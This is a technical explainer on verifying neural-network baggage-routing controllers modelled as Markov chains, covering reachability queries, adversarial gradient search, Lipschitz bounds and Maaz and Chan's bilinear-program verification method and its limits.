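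In the example, the calculation starts with p = q = 0.9, which gives expected times of 11.46 seconds from A and 19.65 from B. From A, the direct exit takes 10 seconds and the detour through B takes 24.65, so the worst case has p at its minimum of 0.6. From B, going straight to the sink takes 20 seconds and returning to A takes only 16.46, so q stays at 0.9. Solving again with these values raises the expected time from A to 16.04 seconds. Returning to A from B now takes 21.04 seconds, which is slower than the direct exit, so q drops to 0.2. The next solution gives 16.47 seconds from A, and neither probability changes after that.

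For a given sink, the same corner is worst for every source. The routing probabilities for each sink are separate, so the engineer can find the worst case for each sink and combine these using the traffic weights. This gives a bound on the overall mean, but the bound is loose if a perturbation that is bad for one sink is harmless for the rest.

*A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) also used output ranges to verify performance. It bounded a controller's outputs with existing verification tools, then computed sets that contain every state the system could reach. For a simulated car that has to get up a hill, this gave guarantees on the time to reach the goal under several levels of disturbance. Those guarantees bound the time of each individual run. For the bags, only the average delivery time has a bound, because a bag can go round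 the loop between A and B any number of times with positive probability.

### When the worst corner misses the target

Now suppose the airport wants an expected delivery time of at most 16.2 seconds. The worst corner gives 16.47 seconds, but this doesn't show that the controller fails. Separate queries established how low p and q can go, so the two low values may come from different embeddings. Perhaps no single perturbation makes both probabilities low.

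The engineer can start by ruling out the part of the rectangle where the target certainly holds. With q at its minimum of 0.2, T equals 16.2 when p is about 0.6115. With p at its minimum of 0.6, T equals 16.2 when q is about 0.5833. Rounding both thresholds up to be safe, T can exceed 16.2 only if p is at most 0.612 and q is at most 0.584. The remaining question is whether any single perturbation can make both diverters meet these conditions at once.

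This is still an output reachability query, but a larger one. The verifier needs four copies of the network, which all take their inputs from the same three embeddings, and two outputs, D for diverter A and D for diverter B. The bad region is where D for A is at most 0.456 and D for B is at most 0.340. Both conditions are linear, so the query has the same form as before.

To see how the answer can go either way, take two hypothetical controllers in which only one embedding coordinate is uncertain. Call its deviation e, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Both controllers have D = 1.301 + 0.896e at diverter A. At diverter B, one has D = 0.405 + 1.792e, so that p and q rise and fall together, and the other has D = 0.405 − 1.792e, so that they move in opposite directions. (The numbers in the table are rounded.)

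| | e = −1 | e = 0 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together: p, q | 0.60, 0.20 | 0.79, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.90 |
| Together: T | 16.47 s | 13.04 s | 11.46 s |
| Opposite: p, q | 0.60, 0.90 | 0.79, 0.60 | 0.90, 0.20 |
| Opposite: T | 16.04 s | 13.04 s | 11.20 s |

Queries about single diverters give the same answers for both controllers, since p and q have the same ranges in each, but the joint query gives different answers. When the probabilities move in opposite directions, p is at most 0.612 only if e is below about −0.94, where q is at least 0.89. The answer is therefore "no", which proves the 16.2-second target for every permitted perturbation. When the probabilities move together, the answer is "yes", with e = −1 as one possible witness.

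A "yes" needs more care than a "no" because it doesn't always mean that the bound is violated. It comes with specific embeddings, so the engineer runs the controller on them and solves the equations for the actual average time, T. If the embeddings give p = 0.605 and q = 0.3, for example, T is 16.28 seconds, which violates the bound of 16.2. But the verifier might instead return embeddings that give p = 0.61 and q = 0.58, where T is only 16.02. The two thresholds mark out a rectangle of values for p and q, and T exceeds 16.2 only in a roughly triangular part of it in one corner. The second example lies outside that part, so it doesn't disprove the bound, but there could still be a real violation elsewhere in the rectangle.

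### Splitting, and when it stops

When a "yes" turns out to be a false alarm, the engineer splits the rectangle and queries each piece separately. If the cut is at p = 0.606, the query to the left must still include values of q up to 0.584. To the right, T can exceed 16.2 only if q is at most 0.387, so the query can leave out larger values. Together, the two smaller queries exclude the area around p = 0.61 and q = 0.58 that produced the false alarm. Further cuts turn the outline into a finer staircase along the curve where T equals 16.2.

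It makes sense to cut along p because T depends on it much more strongly. There is a neat formula for the sensitivity:

∂T/∂p = (expected visits to A) × (time by the direct exit − time by way of B)

At the worst corner, a bag visits A 1.47 times on average, and the two times are 10 and 26.18 seconds. The slope for p is therefore 1.47 × (10 − 26.18), or about −24, so lowering p by 0.01 adds roughly a quarter of a second. The slope for q is 0.59 × (20 − 21.47), or about −0.87. Lowering q by 0.01 adds less than a hundredth of a second, so dividing q's range finely would mostly waste queries.

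Whether the process ever finishes depends on the true worst case, which we can call M, compared with the target.

If M is below the target, splitting eventually produces a proof. Once the cells are small enough, T varies within each one by less than the gap between M and the target. T is then below the target throughout any cell that contains an achievable pair (p, q), so that cell passes the corner check. A cell that fails the check therefore contains no achievable pair, and a complete verifier will return "no". If M is 16.1 seconds, for example, cells 0.003 wide in p and 0.03 wide in q are small enough, and 52 of them cover the whole rectangle. Many would pass the corner check without a query.

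If M is above the target, splitting eventually produces a counterexample. The cells around the worst achievable pair become small enough to lie entirely above the target, and any witness from such a cell is a real violation.

If M is exactly 16.2, the target holds, but the cells around the worst pair may keep failing the corner check no matter how small they get. An engineer can handle this by choosing a tolerance in advance, for example by accepting a proof that M is at most 16.21 instead of 16.2. A hundredth of a second won't matter to an airport, and floating-point arithmetic makes a proof with no margin doubtful anyway.

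Engineers can also split the perturbation set, cutting the box of embeddings into smaller boxes and finding new ranges for p and q on each. The ranges shrink as the boxes do, and the shared embeddings can no longer move p and q to separate extremes, so a corner check on each box may be enough. However, thirty nodes with ten-dimensional embeddings have 300 coordinates, and halving each one just once would give 2^300 boxes, far too many to check. If engineers split the probabilities instead, the number of cells depends on the number of diverters, which is smaller, but halving every range for 20 diverters still gives about a million cells. Both approaches depend on most of the splits being unnecessary.

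*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (2025) avoids the separate steps. It encodes the network and the Markov chain in one bilinear program, an optimisation problem containing products of two variables, and solves for the worst case directly.

### What it costs in practice

Buzhinsky and Shalyto tested their method and concluded that sound and complete verification is feasible for this kind of controller, but notably slower than using gradients to search for bad inputs. The *DQNroute* documentation also warns that verification may be slow.

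Query size largely explains this. If the network has 100 ReLUs, a query about one diverter has 200, a joint query about two has 400, and a joint query about six has 1,200. The worst-case number of on/off patterns doubles with every added ReLU, so feasibility on one conveyor system is weak evidence of feasibility on a much larger one. Small perturbations make verification easier because they leave most ReLUs fixed on or off, and a target with some slack may never need a joint query.

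Verification is slow in areas other than baggage handling too. Kaulen, König and Hoos describe branch-and-bound methods as the state of the art for checking a network's robustness, but say these methods still require immense computational resources. They predict how long verification will take, so that computing time can go where it is most useful. This seems well suited to proving bounds on expected delivery time, where a proof may depend on dozens of queries and one that will never finish can hold up all the others.

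The queries also have a lot in common, so a verifier that starts from scratch each time repeats work. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes how to reuse some of it. During a search, the verifier records conflicts, which are combinations of ReLU phases it has found to be impossible. For instance, it may find that no permitted input turns neuron 12 on and neuron 40 off while keeping p at or below 0.612. If the next query is stricter, with p at or below 0.606, the same combination must still be impossible, because every solution of the stricter query would also solve the looser one. The verifier can therefore skip that branch. The technique works with any branch-and-bound verifier, and the paper reports an implementation in Marabou, tested on three tasks, including verification with input splitting.

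Splitting the rectangle of probabilities produces this kind of sequence, where each query narrows an earlier one. But if the engineer relaxes a threshold or enlarges ε, the old conflicts may no longer hold, and the verifier has to discard them. For example, if the verifier answers "no" at 0.5 in the search for a probability's minimum, the next query, at 0.75, is looser and can't reuse the first query's conflicts.

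### Searching for slow deliveries with gradients

The faster method in the comparison is a search for adversarial examples, which here means embeddings within the permitted set that make deliveries as slow as possible. *DQNroute* implements it with projected gradient descent. The program starts from some embeddings, computes the routing probabilities and solves for the expected delivery time. It then works out how that time would respond to a small change in each coordinate. It moves all the coordinates a little way in the direction that increases the time, and if any of them has left the permitted box, it puts them back at the edge. Then it repeats. (The name says "descent" because the standard form of the algorithm minimises something. Here that is minus the delivery time.)

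The sensitivity formula gives the effect of each probability on T. The slope of the softmax function, p(1 − p), gives the effect of the score difference on the probability, and backpropagation, the ordinary method for training neural networks, gives the effect of the embeddings on the score difference. A step takes little computation, about as much as a step of training, and requires no case analysis of the ReLUs.

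On the hypothetical controller whose probabilities move together, a search starts at e = 0, where the average is 13.04 seconds, and moves 0.4 at a time. The average rises to 14.05 seconds at e = −0.4 and 15.50 at e = −0.8. The next step would leave the box, so the program shortens it to end at e = −1, where the average is 16.47. The search therefore refutes the 16.2-second target in three steps, and anybody can confirm the result by running the controller on that last input.

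On the controller whose probabilities move in opposite directions, the same search climbs to 16.04 seconds and stops. This is the true worst case, but the search can't prove it because it has tried only four of infinitely many inputs. In a real network with hundreds of input coordinates, the search may stop at a local peak, where every small move makes deliveries faster even though a distant set of embeddings makes them much slower. It may also start where the relevant ReLUs are all off and the gradient is zero. Restarting from many random points helps, but it can't prove a bound.

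The search and the verifier establish different things and work well together, so the difference in speed isn't a reason to prefer one over the other. The slowest average that the search finds is a lower limit on the worst case, and the lowest bound that the verifier proves is an upper limit. If the search reaches 16.04 seconds and the corner check gives 16.47, then targets below 16.04 are refuted and targets of 16.47 or more are proved. The engineer only needs the computationally intensive joint query for targets in between, and can skip it if the two numbers are close enough for the airport's purposes.

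### After one learning update

Everything so far assumes frozen weights. DQN-Routing normally keeps learning, and *DQNroute* includes a separate check of how a single step of gradient descent affects expected delivery time.

With a squared-error loss, the adjustment that the sender makes after a hop has the form

new weights = old weights + s · g

where g is the gradient of the sender's score with respect to the weights, and s is a number proportional to the difference between that score and its target, which includes the neighbour's reply. The current weights and the nodes involved determine g completely. Everything uncertain about the update, such as an unusually long belt time or a misleading reply from the neighbour, enters through s. For a particular combination of nodes, then, the expected delivery time after the update is a function of one number, F(s). This is presumably why *DQNroute*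 treats the problem as one about functions with a single numerical input.

Marabou is a poor fit for this check, even though there is only one unknown. It is designed for networks with fixed weights, where every neuron's input is a piecewise-linear function of the network's input. Here the weights vary with s. The first layer's output is piecewise linear in s, but the second layer multiplies it by weights that also contain s, which produces s² terms, and the third layer produces s³ terms.

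*DQNroute* relies on Lipschitz constants instead. A function F has Lipschitz constant K if its value never changes by more than K times the change in its input. Knowing K makes it possible to prove a bound from a finite number of evaluations. Between two points a and b, F can rise from its value at a with slope at most K, and it has to come down to its value at b with slope at most K, so its highest possible value in between is

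(F(a) + F(b))/2 + K(b − a)/2

Suppose s runs from 0 to 1, K is 4, and the expected delivery times at s = 0, 0.5 and 1 are 14.0, 14.6 and 14.9 seconds. The formula gives at most 14.3 + 1 = 15.3 seconds on the left half and at most 14.75 + 1 = 15.75 seconds on the right half. This proves a 16-second target but not a 15.5-second one. If evaluating F at s = 0.75 gives 14.8 seconds, the two new pieces have bounds of 15.2 and 15.35 seconds, which proves the 15.5-second target as well. With a correct K, repeated halving settles any target that doesn't exactly equal the maximum expected delivery time, just as splitting does for the embeddings. It also takes little computation, because there is only one dimension to divide.

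The method's weak point is the Lipschitz constant K, which the documentation describes as an estimate. The proof is valid only if K is at least as large as the true constant. A value calculated from guaranteed limits on the weights and activations meets this condition, but it is often so large that the method needs an enormous number of evaluations. A value based on the steepest slope in a sample is smaller but may be too small, in which case the bound can be wrong.

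*DQNroute* also has a search to accompany this check, which plots how expected delivery time changes with the update and gives an approximate maximum without a guarantee. Both the check and the search cover only one update at one combination of nodes. An airport with 20 diverters and four sinks could have 160 combinations of diverter, exit and destination to check. DQN-Routing learns after every hop, so an operator who left learning on would have to repeat all the checks after each update, starting from the new weights.

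## Does the method extend to other processes with learned probabilities?

Baggage routing is one of many processes in which a trained model supplies the probabilities of a Markov chain. In a health-economic study, for example, the states might be degrees of disability, and a model might predict how likely each one is from a patient's age and sex. Maaz and Chan cover the general case in *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters*. The trained models can be neural networks, decision trees or linear models, and they can supply the transition probabilities, the reward or cost of each state, or the probability of starting in each state.

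The method comes with a Python package. Maaz and Chan (2025) point out in *markovml* that existing tools could verify a Markov process or a machine learning model, but not a system that combines the two. *DQNroute* had already combined them for baggage, but only for its own controllers.

### The whole problem as one program

A single vector x holds all the uncertain inputs, and the set X contains the values x may take. Every model takes the same x as input. For the airport, x would contain the embeddings of all the nodes.

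Write θ for the list of all the models' outputs. Affine equations, which multiply the outputs by constants and add them up, turn θ into the starting distribution π, the transition matrix P and the rewards r. A diverter's output p, for instance, gives two entries of the matrix, p and 1 − p. For the total reward, the rest of the problem is

maximise πᵀv, where v = r + λPv

The column v lists the expected total reward from each state, and πᵀv is its average over the starting states. The discount factor λ, which is less than 1, makes each step's reward count for slightly less than the previous step's. Apart from this discount, the value equation has the same structure as the one for expected delivery time.

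The expected hitting time is the average number of moves before a process reaches its target. Its value equation is v = 1 + Qv, where 1 is a column of ones and Q contains the probabilities of moving between non-target states. Delivery time in seconds doesn't quite fit this equation, which counts every move as 1, or the earlier one, which requires a discount. Replacing the column of ones with the average belt times fixes this, and the algebra barely changes.

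With that replacement, the two-diverter example becomes

maximise t_A, where

t_A = 5 + 5p + t_B − p·t_B

t_B = 5 + 15q + t_A − q·t_A

along with the constraints that tie p and q to the network and the network to x. The products p·t_B and q·t_A make this a bilinear program. If p and q were fixed numbers, both equations would be linear. But p, q, t_A and t_B are all unknown, and the solver has to choose them together.

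In this form, each diverter adds one equation and at most two products, whereas the explicit formula for T can have up to 2ⁿ terms for n diverters. If the starting distribution also came from a model, the objective would contain products too, such as the probability of starting at A times t_A.

### Narrowing the ranges first

A commercial solver such as Gurobi can solve the program as it stands, but often takes a very long time. Maaz and Chan therefore compute limits on all the variables first and give them to the solver.

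They begin by finding the smallest and largest value of each model output over X. Each of these is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The whole numbers encode the on/off patterns. To represent y = ReLU(a), where a is between −0.4 and 0.4, the program adds a switch z that can only be 0 or 1, with the constraints

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ a,  y ≤ 0.4z,  y ≤ a + 0.4(1 − z)

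These constraints force y to be 0 when the switch z is 0 and to equal a when z is 1. A decision tree can have a switch for every leaf, with exactly one on. Linear models need no switches. Probabilities from a softmax also need an approximation of the exponential function.

Suppose these programs give the ranges from the previous section, 0.6 to 0.9 for p and 0.2 to 0.9 for q. The next step is to substitute these ranges into the affine equations. The probability of going from A to B is 1 − p, so it lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the probability of returning from B to A lies between 0.1 and 0.8. The average belt time for the next move is 5 + 5p from A, which is at most 9.5 seconds, and 5 + 15q from B, which is at most 18.5 seconds.

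From either diverter, the chance of another move is at most 0.8, so a bag makes at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 moves on average. Each move takes at most 18.5 seconds on average, so 5 × 18.5 = 92.5 seconds is a crude upper limit on both expected times.

Interval Gauss-Seidel then tightens this limit. The ordinary Gauss-Seidel method solves linear equations by repeatedly recomputing each unknown from the latest values of the others. The interval version does the same with ranges, and keeps only the overlap between the old range and the new one. In the example, the upper limits follow

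t_A ≤ 9.5 + 0.4·t_B,  t_B ≤ 18.5 + 0.8·t_A

| | Limit on t_A | Limit on t_B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 92.5 s | 92.5 s |
| Round 1 | 46.5 s | 55.7 s |
| Round 2 | 31.8 s | 43.9 s |
| Round 3 | 27.1 s | 40.2 s |
| Eventually | 24.9 s | 38.4 s |

The true worst case over the rectangle of probabilities is 16.47 seconds from A, so the bound of 24.9 seconds is still loose. The method treats every entry as independent, so it combines the 9.5 seconds that belong to p = 0.9 with the 0.4 that belongs to p = 0.6. Checking the corners avoids this because each corner has a single value of p.

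The last step is to give the solver the whole program, including the network and all the limits. For each product, such as p·t_B, the solver introduces a new variable and encloses it between linear limits. The error is at most a quarter of the product of the widths of the two ranges. With p between 0.6 and 0.9, and t_B between 8.9 and 38.4 seconds, that is at most 2.2 seconds. Without an upper limit on t_B, there would be no finite enclosure. The solver then splits the ranges and encloses the product more tightly on each part, a method called spatial branch and bound.

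This final solve replaces the joint queries and the staircase of rectangles. The two hypothetical controllers from the previous section have identical ranges for p and q, but the program would give a worst case of 16.47 seconds for one and 16.04 for the other, because it includes the input that both probabilities depend on.

### When Gauss-Seidel gives the tightest limits

Maaz and Chan give a condition under which interval Gauss-Seidel finds the hull, the smallest rectangle that contains all the solutions. It does so if the matrix of upper limits on the transition probabilities has a spectral radius below 1/λ. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among a matrix's eigenvalues. Roughly, after many multiplications by the matrix, each further multiplication stretches a column of numbers by this factor. When the condition holds, a rise in one state's limit feeds back into itself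 with a factor less than 1, so the limits settle instead of growing.

The paper illustrates this with two states, a discount factor of 0.97 and rewards between 0 and 100. The transition probabilities have these ranges:

| | To state 1 | To state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.2–0.5 |
| From state 2 | 0.1–0.4 | 0.5–0.6 |

The spectral radius of the upper limits is 0.6 + √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 1.05. This exceeds 1/0.97, about 1.03, so the condition fails, and the paper's upper limit for the value of state 1 is 6,666.67. Lowering the 0.4 to 0.3 reduces the spectral radius to 0.99, so the condition holds, and the limit falls to 4,694.80.

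The example shows the right tendency, but its numbers are wrong. After the change, the probabilities from state 2 can add up to at most 0.9 when they have to add up to 1, so no Markov chain fits the new ranges. Both limits on the value are also too high. A process that earns at most 100 per step can't have a discounted total above 100/(1 − 0.97) = 3,333.33, which is also what the paper's formula gives for the initial limit. The example's 6,666.67 is exactly twice that, perhaps from adding the two states' maximum rewards instead of taking the larger. Solving the equations with all the entries of the changed example at their upper limits gives 2,688.38, which should be the edge of the hull.

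The difficulty extends beyond this example. A complete transition matrix always has a spectral radius of exactly 1, and raising its entries can't reduce that. The matrix of upper limits therefore has a spectral radius of at least 1, and with λ = 0.97 the condition can hold only if that radius is between 1 and 1.03, which leaves little room for the probabilities to vary. The final answer is still sound, since a loose limit is valid, but this suggests that Gauss-Seidel may not help much with discounted rewards.

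### What the experiments measured

The paper's experiments compare the method with solving the same program directly with Gurobi. Maaz and Chan trained models on randomly generated data with five input variables, each ranging from −1 to 1. They ran ten instances of each configuration, with a limit of 20 minutes per problem.

| What varied | Sizes | Outcome for the new method |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 5 to 200 | Faster than direct solving |
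| Number of models | 3 to 21 | Faster than direct solving |
| Depth of decision trees | 2 to 8 | On average 117 times faster at depth 6 and 391 times at depth 8 |
| Neural networks | 1 or 2 hidden layers of 5 to 20 neurons | Solved all instances with one hidden layer and most with two; direct solving never finished |

At depth 8, direct solving took 665.3 seconds on average and the new method took 1.7, a speed-up of about 390 times. The abstract's claim of up to 100 times is therefore modest. The timing comparison also leaves out instances that a method failed to solve to optimality, which probably favours direct solving.

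Maaz and Chan also repeated the depth-8 test with parts of their method removed. Direct solving took 711 seconds on average. Adding limits on the model outputs reduced the time to 292 seconds, and carrying those limits over to the chain reduced it to 282. Adding the crude initial limit on the values, a one-line formula, cut it to 1.85 seconds, which was the largest single speed-up at about 153-fold. Adding Gauss-Seidel made no measurable difference, with a time of 1.89 seconds. Maaz and Chan switched off presolve, Gurobi's stage for simplifying a problem before the search, in every run, which weakened the baseline. With presolve on, the gap might be smaller.

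The method slows down with neural networks. Each instance used three, one each for the rewards, the starting distribution and one row of the transition matrix. When each network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, for a total of 120 ReLUs, the method often ran out of time. A single ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs. Maaz and Chan acknowledge this limit and suggest using techniques from α,β-CROWN. These would help most in the first step, where each problem involves only a network and its inputs, but the final program would still contain every network in full.

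The experiments don't show that the method could handle an airport baggage system with 20 diverters, which would have 20 learned rows for each destination, all from neural networks. The experiment with 200 states had only one learned row, and the one with 21 models used linear and logistic regressions.

### Patients after a cardiac arrest

The paper's case study reanalyses a cost-benefit model of patients who had a cardiac arrest outside hospital, based on data from 22,017 cases in Canada. On discharge, each patient has a score on the modified Rankin scale, from 0 for perfect health to 6 for death. The Markov chain has 20 states: seven for the score at discharge, six for the first year afterwards, six for later years, and death.

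A decision tree predicts the probabilities of the seven discharge scores from the patient's age and sex, features of the arrest and the time before defibrillation. The rewards are yearly net monetary benefits, the money value of the health gained minus the costs. Maaz and Chan restricted the inputs to one sex at a time and maximised the total reward. The maximum for men was about 50% higher than for women, which they connect with published findings that women have at least 50% higher mortality after such an arrest.

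That comparison needs care because a maximum applies to the most favourable permitted combination of inputs, while a mortality figure covers a whole population. With a decision tree, the maximum comes from a single leaf, which may represent few patients. The case study does show that an analyst can answer a question about every patient in a subgroup with only the trained model and no patient records.

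It is also a much easier problem than the airport's. The transition probabilities and rewards after discharge are fixed numbers from the medical literature, so linear equations give the value of every state. Only the starting distribution is unknown, and the objective is linear in it, so the case study doesn't test the bilinear part of the method.

### Processes without a discount

Hitting times have no discount, so they need an extra condition to keep the expected time finite. Maaz and Chan require every row of Q to add up to less than 1, so the process must have some chance of reaching its target in one move from every other state. Strict inequalities are awkward for a solver, so the software requires each row to add up to at most 1 − 10⁻⁶.

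The two-diverter example meets this condition whenever p and q are at least 10⁻⁶. If we add a diverter C upstream that sends bags to A or B, its row adds up to exactly 1, because no bag goes from C straight to the sink. The expected time from C is still finite, but the program's condition rules the chain out. In this small case, the engineer can leave C out of the chain and treat its routing probabilities as the starting distribution. In a large airport, most diverters are several moves from any sink and many are on loops, so the condition would have to change. Requiring a route to the sink from every location would be enough.

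The method can also be unsound. If p and q are both zero, the value equations have no finite solution, so the solver treats that input as infeasible and leaves it out of the maximum. The reported worst case could then be 17 seconds even though the bag never arrives for one permitted input. Softmax keeps p above zero, but if the direct exit's score is 14 lower than the other one, p is less than 10⁻⁶, and the software's condition excludes that input too. The first step of the algorithm can be used to check for this problem. If the smallest possible p and q over all of X are above 10⁻⁶, the condition excludes nothing in this example.

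The initial limit also becomes much weaker. With rows that may add up to 1 − 10⁻⁶, the general formula gives a limit of a million moves on average. In the two-diverter example, Gauss-Seidel lowers this to about 2.06 moves from A in fewer than 20 rounds, although the same step made no difference for discounted rewards. It works because the spectral radius of the upper limits on Q is 0.57, and hitting times require a value below 1. With wider ranges or more loops, this condition can fail. The limits then stay close to a million moves, and the enclosures are too loose to be useful. All the paper's timed experiments use discounted rewards, so they don't show how often this happens.

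Better limits may already be available from work on imprecise Markov chains, in which the transition matrix can be any member of a given set. *Upper Expected Meeting Times for Interdependent Stochastic Agents* (2025) separates the states from which the process may never reach its target, where the largest expected time is infinite. For the remaining states, efficient iterative algorithms compute the largest expected time over the set of matrices. Ordinary hitting times count moves, but *Lower and Upper Expected Hitting Times for Weighted Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) covers weighted chains, for which belt times are a natural choice of weights.

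For the ranges in the two-diverter example, the largest expected times are 16.47 seconds from A and 21.18 from B, well below Gauss-Seidel's 24.9 and 38.4. An engineer could give these limits to the bilinear solver, which would then only have to account for the input that p and q share.

### How exact is a maximum that contains exponentials?

Maaz and Chan describe their method as exact and say that it solves the problem to global optimality. The constraints exactly represent linear models, decision trees, and ReLU networks without a softmax. Softmax contains exponentials, which no finite set of linear constraints and switches can reproduce exactly.

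Ordinary network verification can often leave out softmax. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) explains that the largest output of softmax belongs to the largest input, so softmax isn't needed to determine which class has the highest score. It wasn't needed for the queries in the previous section either, because each threshold on a probability was converted into a threshold on a score difference. In the bilinear program, however, the probability multiplies an expected time, so the solver needs its numerical value.

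Maaz and Chan use Gurobi's dynamic piecewise-linear approximation for this. Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints* describes the procedure as another form of spatial branch and bound. The solver encloses the curve between straight lines, solves the resulting linear problem, then splits the range and draws tighter lines on each part.

For diverter A, p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as the score difference rises from 0.41 to 2.20. A straight line between those two points is at most 0.036 below the curve. After one split in the middle, the two shorter lines are at most 0.009 below it. Since the lines enclose the curve, the linear problem contains every true solution and some false ones. The solver can therefore overestimate the worst delivery time at an intermediate stage, but in exact arithmetic it can't underestimate it.

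Gurobi's older static approximation replaces the curve with a fixed chain of line segments before the search begins, so it doesn't have this property. In the documentation's example, the constraints y = 2x − 1 and y = x² have a solution at x = 1, but the segments pass slightly above that point and the solver reports that the problem has no solution. A verifier that made the same mistake would report a false proof.

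Even with the dynamic method, results are exact only within the solver's tolerances. The search stops when the best solution and the proved limit are close enough, so a safety claim should rely on the proved limit. Gurobi also lets each constraint be violated by up to 10⁻⁶ by default, and these violations can grow when it breaks a complicated expression into simple steps. In an example from the documentation, an error of 10⁻⁶ in an intermediate value makes the final value wrong by almost 0.1.

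The effect of tolerances on delivery time depends on how long bags circulate, so they are harmless for a controller that works reasonably well and matter most for one that hardly ever delivers. At the worst corner of the rectangle, T changes by about 24 seconds per unit of p, so an error of 10⁻⁶ in p changes T by about 0.00002 seconds. If p and q are both 0.0001, the average delivery takes about 50,000 seconds, and the same error changes it by about 250 seconds.

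An engineer can confirm a violation by running the controller on the solver's input. A proof is harder to check, although leaving a margin between the proved limit and the target gives some protection against errors. Marabou has an advantage here because it produces certificates for its proofs.

### The software and related work

To use *markovml*, an analyst creates a Markov process, adds a trained scikit-learn or PyTorch model, and links the model's outputs to the process. *markovml* supports PyTorch networks with linear and ReLU layers and an optional softmax at the end. DQN-LE doesn't have this form, because its softmax combines the scores from two separate runs. The doubled network from the previous section would fit if it kept both scores as outputs and ended in a softmax.

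The package requires Gurobi 12.0.0. A free licence is enough for small problems, including a reduced set of the experiments that takes a couple of minutes. The full set needs a full licence and takes several days. The version 13 edition of Gurobi's *Nonlinear Constraints* deprecates the function constraints that handle one simple function at a time, along with their static approximation. It recommends entering a whole expression as one nonlinear constraint, so that the solver can measure the error in the original expression and try to correct it.

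Other software could express the same optimisation problem. *MathOptAI.jl v1.0 is released* (Dowson, Kof and Parker, 2026) announces a library that embeds trained models in optimisation problems written in Julia. Its example is a network with 784 inputs, 32 ReLUs and a ten-way softmax. An analyst would have to write the Markov chain's value equations by hand and would still need a solver that proves global optimality.

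A similar problem arises in probabilistic model checking when analysts estimate transition probabilities from observed frequencies, because they often give each probability its own confidence interval. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker argue in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* that this ignores dependencies between probabilities that share an underlying quantity. They instead write the probabilities as expressions in shared parameters and transfer the statistical uncertainty to those parameters, a method they implemented as an extension of PRISM in 2026. Their uncertainty comes from limited data and the airport's comes from a network's input, but in both cases separate ranges lose the dependencies between probabilities.

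## Where does the method stop working for other controllers?

The airport controller is unusually easy to verify. Many other learned controllers break at least one assumption the calculation needs, though some of these failures are easy to fix. The two-diverter example, where p and q are the probabilities that A and B send a bag straight to the sink, can show most of these failures.

### Controllers that also receive belt loads

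The equations for expected delivery time have one unknown per state, so the engineer must be able to list the states. If the controller also receives the load on each of 20 belts, measured in 10 levels, the loads alone have 10^20 combinations, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 800 million terabytes. Continuous inputs, such as the exact position of every bag, can't be listed. A later section covers methods that don't need a list.

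The running-or-idle signals that Mukhutdinov and colleagues gave their routers can have the same effect, even though fourteen conveyors have a manageable 16,384 on/off patterns. A conveyor stops only after it has carried no bags for a set number of seconds, so the next pattern depends on how long each conveyor has been empty and where all the other bags are. The pattern therefore isn't a Markov state by itself, and adding the missing information makes the number of states enormous again.

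One way to shorten a list is to include only the states that the trained controller can reach. This works well for a controller that always makes the same choice in the same state. It helps much less with softmax, which gives every exit some probability and so makes nearly every state reachable.

An engineer who needs only an upper bound can do better by letting the load inputs take any permitted value in the reachability queries and finding ranges for p and q that hold for every load. If these ranges are again 0.6 to 0.9 for p and 0.2 to 0.9 for q, the earlier bound of 16.47 seconds from A remains valid, even if changing loads give the same bag a different p on each visit.

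The reason is that at A, for any p in its range, the next belt time plus the worst-corner time from wherever the bag lands averages at most 16.47 seconds. The same holds at B, where the worst-corner time is 21.18 seconds. The time already spent plus the worst-corner time still to come therefore never rises on average, and it starts at 16.47 seconds. This argument also covers a controller that keeps learning, as long as p and q stay within their ranges. But a controller that responds strongly to traffic will have wide ranges, and responding to traffic is the main reason to use a learned controller.

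### Bags that get in each other's way

Even with the ranges, the argument holds only if the average time on each belt is known, and congestion changes that time. In the general routing problem that Mukhutdinov and colleagues define, the cost of a link depends on the other traffic, and each router observes only part of the network's state.

Suppose two bags reach A together, and B sends everything to the sink, so the direct exit takes 10 seconds and the detour takes 25. If both bags take the direct exit, one of them has to wait an extra 20 seconds. That happens with probability p² and adds 10 seconds per bag on average, so the mean delivery time is

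25 − 15p + 10p²

At p = 0.9, the mean delivery time with two bags is 19.6 seconds, whereas the single-bag formula gives 11.5. That formula also implies that p should be as high as possible, but with two bags the mean is lowest at p = 0.75. Above that, sending more bags by the short route makes deliveries slower.

The simulated baggage system shows a similar but smaller effect. In a test that began like the uneven-traffic test and then steadily increased the number of bags, average delivery time rose from 42.0 to 49.8 seconds with DQN-Routing and from 38.0 to 42.3 seconds with shortest-path routing.

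An exact repair would put all the bags into one Markov chain. With 27 conveyor sections, five bags have about 14 million possible arrangements and ten bags have about 200 trillion, before counting any new arrivals. A more practical repair is to guarantee an upper limit on every belt time, for example by limiting how many bags can enter at once, and to use those upper limits in the equations. In the two-bag example, the direct exit never takes more than 30 seconds, which gives a sound bound of 29.5 seconds at p = 0.9, 10 seconds above the true mean.

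### Bags that never arrive

*Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* defines expected hitting time only for processes that reach their target with probability 1. The engineer has to establish separately that the process does so, and even then the expected hitting time may have no finite bound. In the two-diverter example, no such bound exists if permitted inputs can bring both p and q arbitrarily close to zero.

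In exact arithmetic, softmax keeps p and q, the probabilities of leaving the loop, above zero, but they can still be very small. If the score for staying in the loop is 10 higher at both diverters, p and q are about 0.000045 and the average delivery takes 31 hours. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score difference of about 104 makes the probability zero, because the computer rounds anything below about 10⁻⁴⁵ down to zero. If the scores are in seconds and the system doesn't scale them, an exit that the network estimates to be two minutes slower is therefore never used. To fix this, one must prove a lower limit on the probability of leaving the loop before trying to bound the average.

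Bags can also go missing for mechanical reasons. If one bag in a thousand falls off the conveyor and never arrives, the mean delivery time is infinite however good the controller is. The model should include what happens to such a bag. If staff deliver it an hour later, this adds about 3.6 seconds to the mean.

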